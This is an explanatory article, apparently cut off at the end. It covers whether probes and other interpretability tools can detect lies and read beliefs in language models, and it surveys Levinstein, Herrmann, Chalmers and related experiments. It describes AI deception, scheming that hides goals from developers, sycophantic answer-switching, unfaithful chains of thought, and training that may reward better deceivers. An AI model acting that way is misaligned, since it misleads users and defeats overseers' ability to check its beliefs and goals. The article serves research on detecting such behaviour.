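# Philosophers on whether lie detection and belief reading in language models can work

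## What a lie detector for a language model has to read

A language model is a program that predicts how a text will continue, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are built on one. A lie detector for a language model would read the model's beliefs from its internal states and compare them with the model's statements. Since 2022, computer scientists have been building tools that attempt this. Whether such tools can work is partly an experimental question and partly a question about what counts as a belief, so philosophers have taken it up too.

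In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), the philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two early detectors and found that both failed in basic ways. In 2024 they proposed four standards that a belief-like state in a model should meet. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers set the larger aim of logging all of a system's most relevant beliefs and goals over time.

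### Lies, deception and scheming

A system lies when it makes a false statement that it believes to be false. A false answer alone may be an honest mistake, and language models make some kinds of mistakes that people mostly don't. Azaria and Mitchell (2023) describe one in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and commits to each. It may begin a sentence with "Pluto is the smallest", since Pluto used to count as the smallest planet, but few true endings remain after those words. An early version of GPT-4 finished that sentence by calling Pluto the smallest dwarf planet in the solar system, when it is the second largest. The text alone does not show whether the model at any point represented the sentence as false.

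The same gap affects how detectors are tested. Researchers often test them on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known fault. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving found that many of these models do not verifiably believe the opposite of what they say, which makes earlier results, good and bad, hard to interpret.

Deception is broader than lying. To deceive someone is to cause them to hold a false belief on purpose, with or without a false statement. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, takes his example from an American court case. An examiner asked a Mr Bronston whether he had any Swiss bank accounts, and he said no. Asked whether he had ever had one, he replied, "The company had an account there for about six months." The reply was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account. A perfect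 lie detector would not have flagged it. Because it is disputed whether AI systems have intentions, Berger instead defines deception for them as behaviour that causes false beliefs, or lets them continue, and that occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals.

Scheming means pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend while hiding it from them. A scheming model might lie about its goal, give true but misleading answers like Bronston's, or never be asked. Scheming is also defined partly by the model's goal, which a detector that reads only beliefs would miss.

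"Belief" here means an internal state that tracks whether something is true and helps guide what the system does. A system can have beliefs in this sense whether or not it is conscious. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. For example, someone with a credence of 0.25 in rain today thinks the chance of rain is one in four.

A lie detector can look for such a state in the model's activations. The model processes text through a stack of layers, and at each layer it computes an activation for each token, which is a list of numbers (Levinstein and Herrmann also call it an embedding). In GPT-type models, information flows only from earlier tokens to later ones. In "The earth is round", the activation for "The" can't depend on "round", but the activation for "round" can depend on every word before it. If the model computes whether the sentence is true, the end of the sentence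 is therefore a sensible place to look for the result.

A probe is a small separate model that a researcher trains to read some property, such as truth, from these numbers. Its only input is the activation, not the sentence itself. A researcher can use a probe as a lie detector by running it on the model's own statements and flagging each one it scores as false.

### Why asking the model does not settle it

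Levinstein and Herrmann think it would be little use to ask the model what it believes, though that would be much easier. Models confidently state falsehoods, and can do so about themselves. The model also probably answers with whatever reply is reasonable given its training, rather than looking up a record of its internal state and reporting it.

We can infer what people believe from what they do. Someone who keeps buying into the S&P 500 evidently believes that it will rise, even if she never says so. In 2023, Levinstein and Herrmann described a language model's behaviour as strings of tokens, which provide much less evidence of belief. This point is weaker now that many systems retrieve web pages and run code, because those actions are evidence too.

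Their point about context has held up better. A model can base its output on everything in the prompt and also on what the prompt leaves out, so no wording can reveal what the model "really" thinks independently of the conversation. Economists have a similar problem with human subjects, who may treat an experimenter's choice of words as information.

Berger adds an argument specific to deception, which seems the strongest of these arguments. Deception succeeds only when nobody recognises it, so a developer who tries to train deception out of a model by judging its text must assume that the model does not deceive successfully during training. If that assumption is wrong, the training rewards the model for passing the honesty test and may make it a better deceiver. Reading activations might avoid this problem, provided that a model has less control over what it represents as true than over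 what it writes.

### Whether there is any belief to read

Some critics deny that language models have beliefs to find. In a 2021 passage that Levinstein and Herrmann quote, Emily Bender and colleagues argued that a language model is a "stochastic parrot" that stitches together sequences of words according to how such sequences combine in its training data, without reference to meaning and without any model of the world.

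Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, argued along similar lines. A model asked which country lies south of Rwanda may well reply "Burundi". The bare model has computed that "Burundi" is a likely next word, which is different from knowing where Burundi is. It also computes that "little" is likely to follow "Twinkle, twinkle", where there is no fact about the world to know. An encyclopedia also contains the fact about Burundi, but nobody thinks the encyclopedia believes it. Shanahan concluded that the mechanisms inside a bare model, whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to truth.

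Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a language model predicts words, but deny that this shows it has no beliefs. An investor who cares only about profit still needs beliefs about companies to make that profit. Similarly, the ideal agent in decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, cares only about utility but needs probabilities to choose. It scores each option by adding up the utilities of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, and takes the option with the highest score. Tracking the truth could likewise help a language model predict the next word.

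In an example from Azaria and Mitchell, a text that says "The sun orbits the Earth" is fairly likely to go on to say that this is an old misconception, while one that says "The Earth orbits the sun" is more likely to go on to discuss the other planets. A model that distinguishes the true sentence from the false one will predict the continuation better.

This reply defeats the claim that a next-word predictor cannot have beliefs, but it does not show that any particular model has them. Good prediction requires knowing what people will write, which differs from knowing what is true when a mistake is popular. Levinstein and Herrmann themselves point to settings that put little pressure on an agent to form accurate beliefs, and others that favour having no beliefs at all. They conclude that the question is "largely an empirical matter".

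Shanahan also argued that nothing counts as a belief about the world we share unless its holder can update beliefs in light of evidence from that world. The investor example does not address this argument. The journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* rejects the requirement in a note and adds that models could meet it anyway, through training and, more temporarily, through learning from the text of a prompt.

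That is quite different from what Shanahan has in mind. In a later clarification, *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) gives the example of a pot across the room. A person asked whether it is full of water can go and look, whereas a simple chatbot cannot. He also denies holding that language models are "just" predictors and so can never believe anything. He is concerned with when the word "belief" is apt, and he thinks it becomes more apt as a system gains vision, tools and a body. On that view, a model that searches the web and runs code is a better candidate for belief than the text-only systems he first wrote about.

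The dispute is still open. Goldstein and Levinstein have since answered further sceptical challenges, but they also say that the data is not decisive. However, a lie detector only has to read a state that tracks truth and that the system uses, which doesn't require settling whether models have minds. Chalmers suggests speaking of a system's "models" and "goals" where "beliefs" and "desires" seem too loaded, and notes that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70.

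### A probe that learns from labelled statements

The first of the two detectors that Levinstein and Herrmann later tested is a supervised probe, which learns from examples labeled with the right answers. Azaria and Mitchell assembled 6,084 statements, about half of them true, on six topics: cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made the statements from tables. For example, one row of the table of elements gives "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1", and substituting a value from another row gives the false statement "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34".

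They fed each statement to a language model and recorded the activation at the final word, a list of 4,096 numbers, from one of five layers. The probe, a small neural network, used these numbers to estimate the probability that the statement was true. Training adjusted the probe to bring its estimates closer to the labels. As an important precaution, they trained the probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. If it had only learned which facts about cities are true, that would not help it judge statements about animals.

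Guessing would score about 50%. On OPT-6.7b, a model from Facebook, the probe averaged 71% at the best layer. On LLaMA 2 7b it averaged 83%, ranging from 69% on elements to 92% on cities. When asked directly, with a few solved examples in the prompt, OPT scored only about 54%, so its activations held information that direct questioning did not reveal.

The probe did worse on sentences that OPT had written itself, which are the kind a lie detector has to work on. On 245 of these, its best layer scored 64%, or about 71% after Azaria and Mitchell raised the threshold for counting a sentence as true. The false ones also seem to have been ordinary errors, since nobody had instructed OPT to mislead.

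### A probe that learns from consistency

People can label only the statements they can judge, but a lie detector would be most valuable for statements they can't. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) therefore proposes a method that uses no truth labels, called Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS). It relies on the fact that exactly one of a statement and its negation is true.

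CCS turns a question such as "Are cats mammals?" into two texts, x⁺ with the answer "Yes" and x⁻ with the answer "No". The researcher runs the model on both and records an activation for each. These activations differ partly because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", which doesn't help show which text is true. To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues subtract from each activation the average for all texts with the same ending. For each text, the probe then takes a weighted sum of the remaining numbers and converts it to a value between 0 and 1. These values, p(x⁺) and p(x⁻), are supposed to be the probabilities that each text is true.

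Training looks for weights that keep two penalties, or losses, as small as possible on average over all pairs:

- Consistency loss: (1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻))²
- Confidence loss: min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))²

Suppose partway through training the probe gives the cat pair 0.9 for "Yes" and 0.3 for "No". These add up to 1.2, so the consistency loss is 0.2 squared, or 0.04. The smaller value is 0.3, so the confidence loss is 0.3 squared, or 0.09, and the total is 0.13. Other outputs for the same pair would give the following losses.

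| p(x⁺) | p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

A probe could output 0.5 for every statement without penalty under the consistency loss alone, or 0 for every statement under the confidence loss alone. Adding the two losses penalizes both solutions. But the combined loss also pushes a probe's outputs for a statement and its negation from 0.6 and 0.4 towards 0.99 and 0.01, however unsure the language model is. Levinstein and Herrmann therefore hold that CCS can at best show whether a model treats a statement as true or false, not its credence.

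The last two rows have the same total, although they give opposite answers about cats. Neither loss depends on whether cats are mammals. To get an answer, Burns and colleagues average p(x⁺) with 1 − p(x⁻), which for 0.9 and 0.3 gives 0.8, a "Yes". But training doesn't determine whether a high or a low value means "true". When they scored CCS, they used whichever of the two readings was more accurate, so it could not score below 50%.

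Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten sets of questions. Levinstein and Herrmann describe its accuracy as often over 80%, which is a fair summary for the strongest models, such as UnifiedQA at 84.8%. The average, which leaves out one model that had already trained on most of the questions, was 71.2%, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. CCS reached 62.1% on GPT-J, the only one of the six with the design shared by the GPT and LLaMA models.

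One experiment by Burns and colleagues came closer to lie detection. They put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate the errors while still "knowing" the right answer. Most models were unaffected, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS, which reads the model's activations, held steady at 83.8%. UnifiedQA seemed to retain knowledge that its answers did not reflect. However, Burns and colleagues admit in a footnote that models behaved similarly when the preceding answers were correct, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. They did not test CCS on models that actively lie, because they knew of no existing setup for doing so.

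## How to tell whether a probe has found a belief

Both detectors distinguished true statements from false ones better than chance, but that doesn't show they were reading the model's beliefs. Levinstein and Herrmann started with the simplest check, adding the word "not". A probe that reads what a model believes about the earth's orbit should give opposite results for "The earth orbits the sun" and "The earth doesn't orbit the sun".

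### Two failures on negated sentences

They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's supervised probe for LLaMA 30b, a Meta model with 60 layers, and read activations from layers 52, 56 and 60. The probes again did well on topics left out of training. Depending on the layer, they scored 81% to 83% on scientific facts but 37% to 41% on the negations of those facts.

About half of the negated statements are true, so guessing would score 50%. Probes that score lower must be tracking something other than truth. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that it might be how closely words are associated. "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated with or without a "not" in the sentence, so a probe that tracks association would label both "Beijing is in China" and "Beijing is not in China" as true, and be wrong about the second.

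Levinstein and Herrmann then made the test easier by training new probes on all the original topics, including the facts in their positive form, plus 550 negated statements about companies. The new probes still scored only 53% to 60% on the negated facts. Swapping the roles of facts and companies gave similar results.

| Topic | Positive statements | Negations, with none in training | Negations, after the extra training |
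|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

CCS, which uses consistency instead of labels, failed differently. Levinstein and Herrmann trained CCS probes on sentences paired with their negations. The training succeeded by the method's own measure, with a total loss between 0.003 and 0.013, compared with 0.25 for a probe that always outputs 0.5. But the probes' accuracy was only 50% to 57%, and a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

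In the last layer, the probe had learned to detect negation. Its output averaged 0.97 for positive sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, although only about half of each were true. Layer 56 showed the same pattern, and in layer 52 the probe found some other feature unrelated to truth. Burns and colleagues had included a normalization step to hide the difference between a sentence and its negation, but it didn't work here. Levinstein and Herrmann accept that a better normalization might work, but they doubt that it would save the method.

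### Why better data would not be enough

A probe can pass its tests by detecting a property that tends to accompany truth instead of truth itself. Similarly, an image classifier trained only on photos of cows on grass and camels on sand may learn to tell grass from sand, and then call a cow on a beach a camel. Adding photos of cows on sand would fix that. Levinstein and Herrmann argue that this remedy works less well for truth, because researchers can only label statements whose truth is already settled. Those statements also tend to be easy to verify, acceptable to assert and present in textbooks.

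Careful choice of examples rules out some of the other properties a probe might be tracking. Popular errors, for instance, separate "true" from "commonly believed". But separating "true" from "true and commonly believed" requires true statements that few people believe, such as some obscure facts. Whoever labeled those statements had to know the answers, so "true and known to experts" fits the labels as well as "true" does. These two properties differ only on statements that nobody can label.

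Wrong labels make it harder to tell what a probe has found. Azaria and Mitchell, for example, label as true the claim that humans have five senses, which most people believe but which isn't clearly true. A probe that tracks common belief may fit such a label better than one that tracks truth.

CCS avoids the labels, but consistency doesn't single out truth either. Take any property P, such as being commonly believed. Either a sentence x is true and has P, or it is false or lacks P. Exactly one of these holds, so their probabilities add up to one:

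Pr(x and P) + Pr(not-x or not-P) = 1

A probe that reads the first from the positive sentence and the second from its negation is therefore perfectly consistent. It must tell the two sentences apart to do this, and the probes on LLaMA 30b evidently could.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, prove more generally that a probe can get the best possible score by tracking any yes-or-no feature of a question. Let h be the feature's value, 1 or 0, and suppose the probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. The two outputs always add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero. The smaller output is always 0, so the confidence loss is zero too.

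They also showed that this happens in practice. They gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, film reviews to classify as positive or negative, and ended each prompt with either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. The CCS probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and many of them predicted the random word perfectly. In a more realistic version, they introduced Alice in the prompt as an expert whom everyone copies and gave her a random opinion. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion rather than whether the review was positive.

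The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them. The probe it finds depends on what is most prominent in the activations, which in ordinary text might be truth. With a model further trained to follow instructions, Farquhar and colleagues had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get an equally clear result. The consistency loss also seems to contribute little, since a standard statistical method that finds the largest difference between the paired activations does about 97% as well without it.

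Even a perfectly accurate probe might not be reading a belief. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine an investor whose uncle is always wrong about whether a share will rise or fall. She can forecast perfectly by reversing his predictions, but her forecasts aren't his beliefs, and he keeps buying the shares he expects to rise. A probe is in the same position as the investor. Its training rewards accurate output, so it will turn whatever the activations contain into right answers, regardless of how the model treats that information.

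In 2023, Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, and Levinstein and Herrmann adopt them for truth. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern for its task, and the pattern must be capable of misrepresenting the property. The investor's forecasts meet the first condition but not the second, because they play no role in the uncle's decisions.

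### A truth direction that survives negation

Models may still have an internal state that tracks truth, and there is some reason to expect one. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small model on text that grouped true statements together and false statements together. The model first memorized individual facts, then more slowly learned to separate true statements from false ones, which improved its predictions of later words.

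Many researchers look for such a state as a direction. An activation made of 4,096 numbers is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. If the activations for true statements lie further along some line than those for false ones, researchers call that line a truth direction. Marks and Tegmark recommend the simplest way to find one, which is to subtract the average activation for false statements from the average for true ones.

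The main reply to the negation problem came from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*. They argue that earlier probes had mixed up two directions. A general direction, t_G, points from false to true for all statements. Another, t_P, points from false to true for positive statements and from true to false for negated ones. They approximate the activation for a statement as

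activation ≈ topic average + τ t_G + τ p t_P

where τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for a positive statement and −1 for a negated one.

The shift from false to true therefore runs along t_G + t_P for positive statements and along t_G − t_P for negated ones. A probe trained only on positive statements learns the sum, t_G + t_P. Its score for true negated statements minus its score for false ones is then proportional to |t_G|² − |t_P|². If t_G and t_P are equally long, the probe can't separate true negations from false ones. If t_P is longer, the probe scores false negations higher than true ones and does worse than chance, as the LLaMA 30b probes did.

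Bürger and colleagues estimated both directions from layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B. A true statement, positive or negated, scored higher along t_G than a false one about 98% of the time (an AUROC of about 0.98, where 0.5 is chance).

Later work suggests that they had measured the model partway through its processing. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of a closely related model, Llama-3.1-8B. Between layers 4 and 10, a probe trained on positive statements about cities ranked the negated ones almost exactly backwards, but in the middle layers it did well on them. At layer 7, t_P accounted for about 38% of the variation related to truth and t_G for about 10%. At layer 12 each accounted for about 33%, and after that t_G accounted for more than t_P.

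This doesn't fully explain what Levinstein and Herrmann found, because they read the last layers of their model, where negation should cause the least trouble. They used an older model, more varied statements and probes that were small neural networks, and any of these could explain the difference.

### Four standards, and one candidate

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose that a belief-like state should meet four standards: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree. The general direction t_G is a good candidate to test against these standards because it was developed in response to Herrmann and Levinstein's own criticism.

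Accuracy requires the decoded beliefs to be mostly true on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer. Beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well, and mostly false ones wouldn't. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring reasonable beliefs instead, since a model trained on falsehoods could reasonably believe them. But it is much harder to say what a model should believe after reading most of the internet than to check whether Paris is in France. The test uses settled facts, and t_G does well on it. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built on t_G was right about 94% of the time on topics left out of training. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because the rival properties fit the labels equally well.

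Coherence requires the readings to fit together. A high reading for "Paris is in France" should come with a low one for its negation, and "the cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". If the reading changes with the wording, it is hard to say what the model believes about the world. The method should also work on combinations of sentences. Researchers can test coherence without labels saying which sentences are true. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but "the number is even or odd" should still get a high reading.

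The general direction passes much of this test. Bürger and colleagues estimated it from affirmative and negated English sentences, and it also separated true from false among sentences joined by "and" or "or" and among German translations. Full coherence would also require that the probability for "A and B" never exceed the probability for A. Coherence alone is not enough to show that a probe has found a belief, because too many properties satisfy it, which is also why CCS fails.

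Uniformity requires the same state, decoded in the same way, to work across subjects. Without it, we couldn't use a probe that works on cities and chemical elements to judge statements in a new field, where we have no labels to check it against. We can test for uniformity by training a probe on some subjects and testing it on others. This standard is also too weak on its own, since a state that marks whether a statement contains the word "not" could meet it.

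The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five. A probe trained on the longer lists scored 0.82, so the model's activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact turned the truth direction almost at right angles to the original. They tested only small models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and did not check whether the models could answer the harder questions. If a model can't answer a question, it may have no belief for a probe to find.

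They also cite a 2025 study by Schouten and colleagues, in which placing a premise before a statement changed the probe's output for that statement. This isn't necessarily a fault, because new information should change what a model believes.

Results from a larger model are more encouraging. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on Llama-3.3-70B in any one of five domains (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well in the others. But the probes did little better than chance, at about 0.55, on sycophantic answers. The researchers asked the model a science question, then asked it again after a user had claimed expertise and endorsed a different answer. They counted a switch to the user's answer as a lie, which is debatable because the model may have come to believe that answer.

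When Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the domains together, including sycophancy, it worked on all of them, so that model does have a general direction. But uniformity was supposed to let a probe read beliefs in domains it hadn't been trained on, and a direction that researchers can find only by training on every domain doesn't allow that. Ying and colleagues also warn that new types of deception may evade even a broadly trained detector.

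The use standard requires the model to rely on the state as it would on a belief when it produces its output. The investor's forecasts fail this standard. To test for use, researchers change the state and see whether the output changes accordingly. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" and asked it to label them TRUE or FALSE. While the model processed a false statement, they shifted its activations along a truth direction, by the distance between the average activations for false and true statements. They scored the result so that 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labeled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones.

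A direction found by subtracting averages, using only statements about cities and their negations, scored 0.85, and it scored 0.97 when used to shift true statements the other way. Directions from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, scored 0.33 and 0.52, though they were about as good at classifying the Spanish statements. Two probes can therefore be equally accurate while the model relies much more on one direction than on the other.

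But passing this test doesn't prove that a state represents truth. Marks and Tegmark also derived a direction by comparing likely last words with unlikely ones in text that was neither true nor false. It scored 0.70 and 0.54, even though it classified some sets of true and false statements worse than chance. Likelihood and truth are strongly correlated for the Spanish sentences, which may explain the result, but Marks and Tegmark list it as unexplained.

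Labelling sentences is also a narrow task. Herrmann and Levinstein suggest asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If pushing its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false makes it choose the newspaper, that state is guiding a decision. But in general it is hard to predict how the model's choices should change without knowing its goals, because an honest model and a deceptive one would both do better with true beliefs but would use them differently.

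Bürger and colleagues left interventions on t_G to future work, so whether their candidate meets this standard is unknown. In the nearest test, Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B along a general direction of their own, and the odds of the right answer against the wrong one fell by about 7% on average across 1,024 factual questions. Most directions specific to one domain raised the odds, with an average rise of about 5% across all such directions. These effects are small, and Ying and colleagues think the general direction may have done worse because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy, which the questions didn't test.

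### Whether a model could have scattered beliefs

If the model uses the specific directions, they can satisfy the use criterion without satisfying uniformity. Suppose a model tracks truths about geography with one state and truths about numbers with another, and relies on each for its own subject. It fails uniformity, but it is hard to see why it wouldn't believe that Paris is in France and that seven is larger than two.

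Herrmann and Levinstein concede that a model that tracks truth piecemeal would have beliefs in some sense, though it would have no single belief-like representation. They call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, because states we can't find systematically are of little use to us. What counts as uniform can therefore change as methods improve. For example, Marks and Tegmark found that probes for more complex sentences work better at later layers. A method that probed the right place for each kind of sentence could be uniform even if the beliefs were in different places.

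The objection seems right about belief. If two models track truth equally well and use that information in the same way, it would be odd for only one of them to have beliefs because it represents them all along one line. States that don't share a line would still have to work together. A model that could judge "Paris is in France" and "seven is larger than two" but not the two joined by "and" would have something less than beliefs. But the coherence requirement already rules out such a model, so uniformity isn't needed for that.

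Scattered beliefs are a serious problem for a lie detector. Researchers would have to know which state to read for each statement, and they can check their choice only in domains where they have labels. If a probe flags nothing in a new domain, the model may be honest there, or its belief may lie along a direction that the probe doesn't read.

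## Chalmers's proposal to log a system's beliefs and goals

A truth probe can show only whether a model seems to treat a given statement as true. Someone has to think of the statement first, and the probe doesn't reveal the model's goals. Chalmers proposes thought logging to remove both limits. A thought-logging system would use facts about how an AI system works to list that system's beliefs, goals and similar attitudes as they change over time.

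### Why active concepts are not enough

Researchers who study the insides of AI systems often look for concepts. But the concepts "kill" and "humans" would both be active in a model whether it was planning to kill humans or following the instruction "don't kill humans". The two cases differ in how the concepts combine into a proposition, which is something that can be true or false, such as "it is hot outside".

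Knowing which proposition a model represents isn't enough to tell whether the model believes it or has it as a goal. A model that represents a coming disaster may believe that it will happen, suppose it for the sake of argument, or have it as a goal. Philosophers call such stances towards a proposition propositional attitudes. The Decoder (2026), in *Philosopher David Chalmers*, gives the example of a model that connects a group of people with refused loans. The model may believe that lenders often turn these people down, or it may aim to get them turned down.

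Chalmers illustrates a log with a system playing chess. In slightly reworded form, it reads:

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Win the game |
| Judgment, with credence 0.8 | Moving the queen to f8 will win |
| Goal | Move the queen to f8 |
| Action | Move the queen to f8 |

These entries both record the move and explain it. Chalmers would like fuller logs that link each attitude to the system's reasons for it and to the mechanism that produced it.

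Some attitudes, such as a judgment that France has won more medals than Australia, are active at a particular moment. Chalmers calls these occurrent. Dispositional attitudes are usually inactive but available. For example, people believe that Paris is the capital of France even while they are asleep. In a neural network, occurrent attitudes would be in the activations, while dispositional ones would be in the weights, the numbers learned in training that stay the same from one text to the next.

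A complete log is impossible because a system may have infinitely many dispositional beliefs. If it believes that Paris is in France, it arguably also believes every claim of the form "Paris is in France or X", such as "Paris is in France or pigs can fly". Chalmers suggests logging only occurrent attitudes (those currently active), or only the most significant ones, or letting researchers search for attitudes that meet some criterion. A log of occurrent attitudes would miss a goal stored in the weights until something activated it.

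### How a state gets its content

Philosophers worked on a version of this task long before language models existed. In the 1970s, Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could work out the beliefs and meanings of someone who speaks an unknown language, using only the person's behaviour. He called this radical interpretation. David Lewis gave his interpreter all the physical facts about a man called Karl, including his brain states, and asked how the interpreter could work out from them what Karl believes, wants and means.

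Nobody could do this for a real Karl, because nobody has all those facts about him. Researchers can get nearly all of them for an AI system, because they can record every activation and run the system again under different conditions. Chalmers therefore thinks Lewis's thought experiment can become a practical project, though he expects it to take decades.

Having all the numbers doesn't tell us what they mean. For that we need a theory of what gives an internal state its content, which philosophers call psychosemantics. Chalmers finds two principles in most such theories:

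- **Information:** a state represents what it carries information about. Some neurons in the visual system represent edges because they fire when an edge is present.
- **Use:** a state represents what it leads the system to deal with. If amplifying a state makes a system talk about cats or look for them, that is evidence that the state represents cats.

These match two of the conditions that Herrmann and Levinstein took from Harding. Harding's remaining condition is that a state must be able to misrepresent. Chalmers treats this as a test for theories of content rather than as something that determines content.

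Accounts of meaning based on information work well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. Accounts based on use handle abstract concepts better, but they often leave several interpretations open. Many recent theories therefore combine information and use.

The classic principle for identifying goals is based on use. A system wants something, roughly, if it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. Information helps much less with goals than with beliefs. A belief that it is raining should tend to occur when it rains, so researchers can compare activations with the weather, but a desire for rain needn't correlate with rain or anything else outside the system. Researchers must therefore rely mainly on what the system does, and the same action can serve many goals.

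### Four methods and what they miss

Chalmers reviewed four methods in a January 2025 draft, and found that none of them came close to a thought log.

| Method | Finds propositions nobody specified | Needs known truths | Reaches goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal tracing | No | Needs a chosen fact to trace | Not as it stands |
| Probes | Only within a fixed format | Yes | Not obviously |
| Sparse autoencoders | Finds concepts, but few propositions | Some, to interpret the results | Not clearly |
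| Chain of thought | Yes | No | Yes, if the text is accurate |

Causal tracing is a way to find where a model holds a fact. Meng and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", and it continued with "Paris". They then corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer gave that answer, and restored the original activations in different places to see which would bring "Paris" back. As expected, restoring the activations just before the output had the largest effect, but restoring those in a certain middle layer also had a large effect.

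Researchers can retrain that layer to make the model say that the tower is in Rome, and even advise people who want to see it to fly there. But the edited model doesn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower", though a person who believed that the tower was in Rome probably would. Chalmers concludes that the method has not found a robust representation of the proposition. He suggests that researchers might extend the method to goals by tracing sentences that begin "My goal is", but this would cover only the goals they thought of.

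Probes rely on information, since researchers train them to match activations with known facts. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read which squares held black or white tiles. They then changed the activations so that a black tile on e4 would read as white. The network's moves became more suitable for a white tile there, so it was using the information the probe had found. The method worked because the researchers knew where the tiles were, and it required a separate probe for each proposition.

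Feng, Russell and Steinhardt partly overcame that second limit in 2024 with propositional probes. One probe finds names in a text, such as Greg, and another finds countries, such as Italy. A further probe matches names to countries. It relies on an earlier finding that when a model links two things, their activations share values in a particular set of dimensions. If the activations for Greg and Italy match in those dimensions, the method outputs LivesIn(Greg, Italy).

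The method can therefore produce combinations that nobody listed in advance, and can match each person to where they live when a text mentions several people. But researchers still have to choose the categories and the relation. The method also extracts the situation a text describes, so its output alone wouldn't show whether the model believes the description or is only supposing it.

Sparse autoencoders are more open-ended. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, then rebuilds the activation from that list. Researchers hope that each number will correspond to one understandable feature. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic built one with 34 million features for the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 100 features were active at a time. One feature responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge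 and pictures of it, and amplifying that feature made Claude talk about the bridge obsessively.

Running such a network while a model works would produce a log of active features, some of them concepts. Just under half of the features seemed interpretable, and Claude itself did the interpreting. Even a perfect list of active concepts would not show how "kill" and "humans" were connected. The published work also did not clearly identify goals. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for sycophancy, but a model can flatter its users without having flattery as a goal, or even having the concept of it.

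A chain of thought is the text that a model writes as it works through a problem before answering. Of the four, it is the closest in form to a thought log, because its sentences can state goals and probabilities directly. The main problem is faithfulness, or whether the text reflects the process that produced the answer. Chalmers cites *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, in which Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models often gave false reasons for their answers. A chain of thought can also leave out important attitudes. If a system doesn't reason in text, any explanation it writes afterwards played no part in its decision.

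Goals are a problem for all four methods. A researcher can train a truth probe on statements she already knows to be true or false, such as "Paris is in France." To train a goal probe in the same way, she would need cases where she already knew the model's goal. Model organisms provide such cases, but only for goals that researchers deliberately trained into them.

### Tools that put activations into words

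Newer tools describe activations in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model trained to answer questions about activations. Researchers insert activations from the original model into the oracle's prompt and ask a question in English, for example about the model's goals.

Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles to answer questions, make yes-or-no classifications, and predict the words before or after a stretch of text from its activations. They wanted the oracles to handle questions very unlike those in training. They also tested the oracles on models whose activations weren't used in training, to see whether the oracles could report information that the text didn't state.

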